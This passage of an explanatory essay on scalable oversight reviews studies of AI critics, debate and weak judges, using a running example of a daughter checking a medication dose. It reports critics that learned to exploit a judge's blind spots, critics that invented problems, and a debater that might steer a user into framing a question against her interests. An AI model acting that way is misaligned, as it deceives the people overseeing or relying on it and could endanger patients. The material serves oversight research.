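A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems and another say whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with a single adviser defending its own solution, which is a fairer comparison than an adviser that must argue for a randomly chosen answer.

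The critic helped in three of the five model combinations tested, cutting judges' approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less of the work with a critic involved and treated the critic's objection as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what it says. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

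An AI critic could easily know more pharmacology than the daughter. The harder condition to meet is that she can check its claims. She can compare a dose with the limit on the packet, but she can't check a claim about how two drugs interact without another source she trusts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given a persuasive explanation with the answer may always defer to the AI.

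If critiques helped people as much as they helped these AI judges, the context holder in the worked example would catch about 40 of the 100 domain errors instead of 30. That would be a useful gain, but 40 is well short of the 60 caught in the version of the example where software helps the context holder. Earlier studies cited by Elasky and colleagues found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

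Models can also work together instead of arguing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models resolve their disagreements step by step before a judge decided. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3 percentage points but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. A layperson might likewise find an agreed explanation easier to follow than a debate, but would get no warning if both models agreed on something false.

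Training may improve critics, though unevenly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models through debates judged by a weaker AI. The critic learned to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots much more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the right solution. The daughter only needs to know that a dangerous dose is wrong to reject it, so a critic that finds real mistakes could be enough. But a critic that exploits her blind spots would make her judgment worse.

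Experts also make mistakes when judging AI outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A layperson with a good critic might match the experts on some tasks while still falling far short of perfect accuracy.

### When the judge is the person who asked

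In these experiments, the judges answered questions that researchers had chosen, and an answer key or published research determined who was right. None of the experiments had real users judge answers to their own questions by their own needs. They therefore show how much help can do for people who lack expertise, but not how much it can do when those people know the case.

Michael and colleagues point out that real users' questions depend on their situation, values and reasons for asking. Debaters would need to learn these from a user's profile, infer them, or ask. For example, if the daughter asks whether a dose is safe, she may not think to mention her parent's failing kidneys.

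A critic could help her most here. If it warned that the dose is dangerous for people with kidney failure, she could supply the missing fact, but she would still have to trust the warning.

Asking users for context also creates an opportunity to mislead them. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater might persuade a user to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the user's interests. For example, a model might convince the daughter that the only question is whether the dose fits the guideline, and she might then never mention that the drug ran out two months ago.
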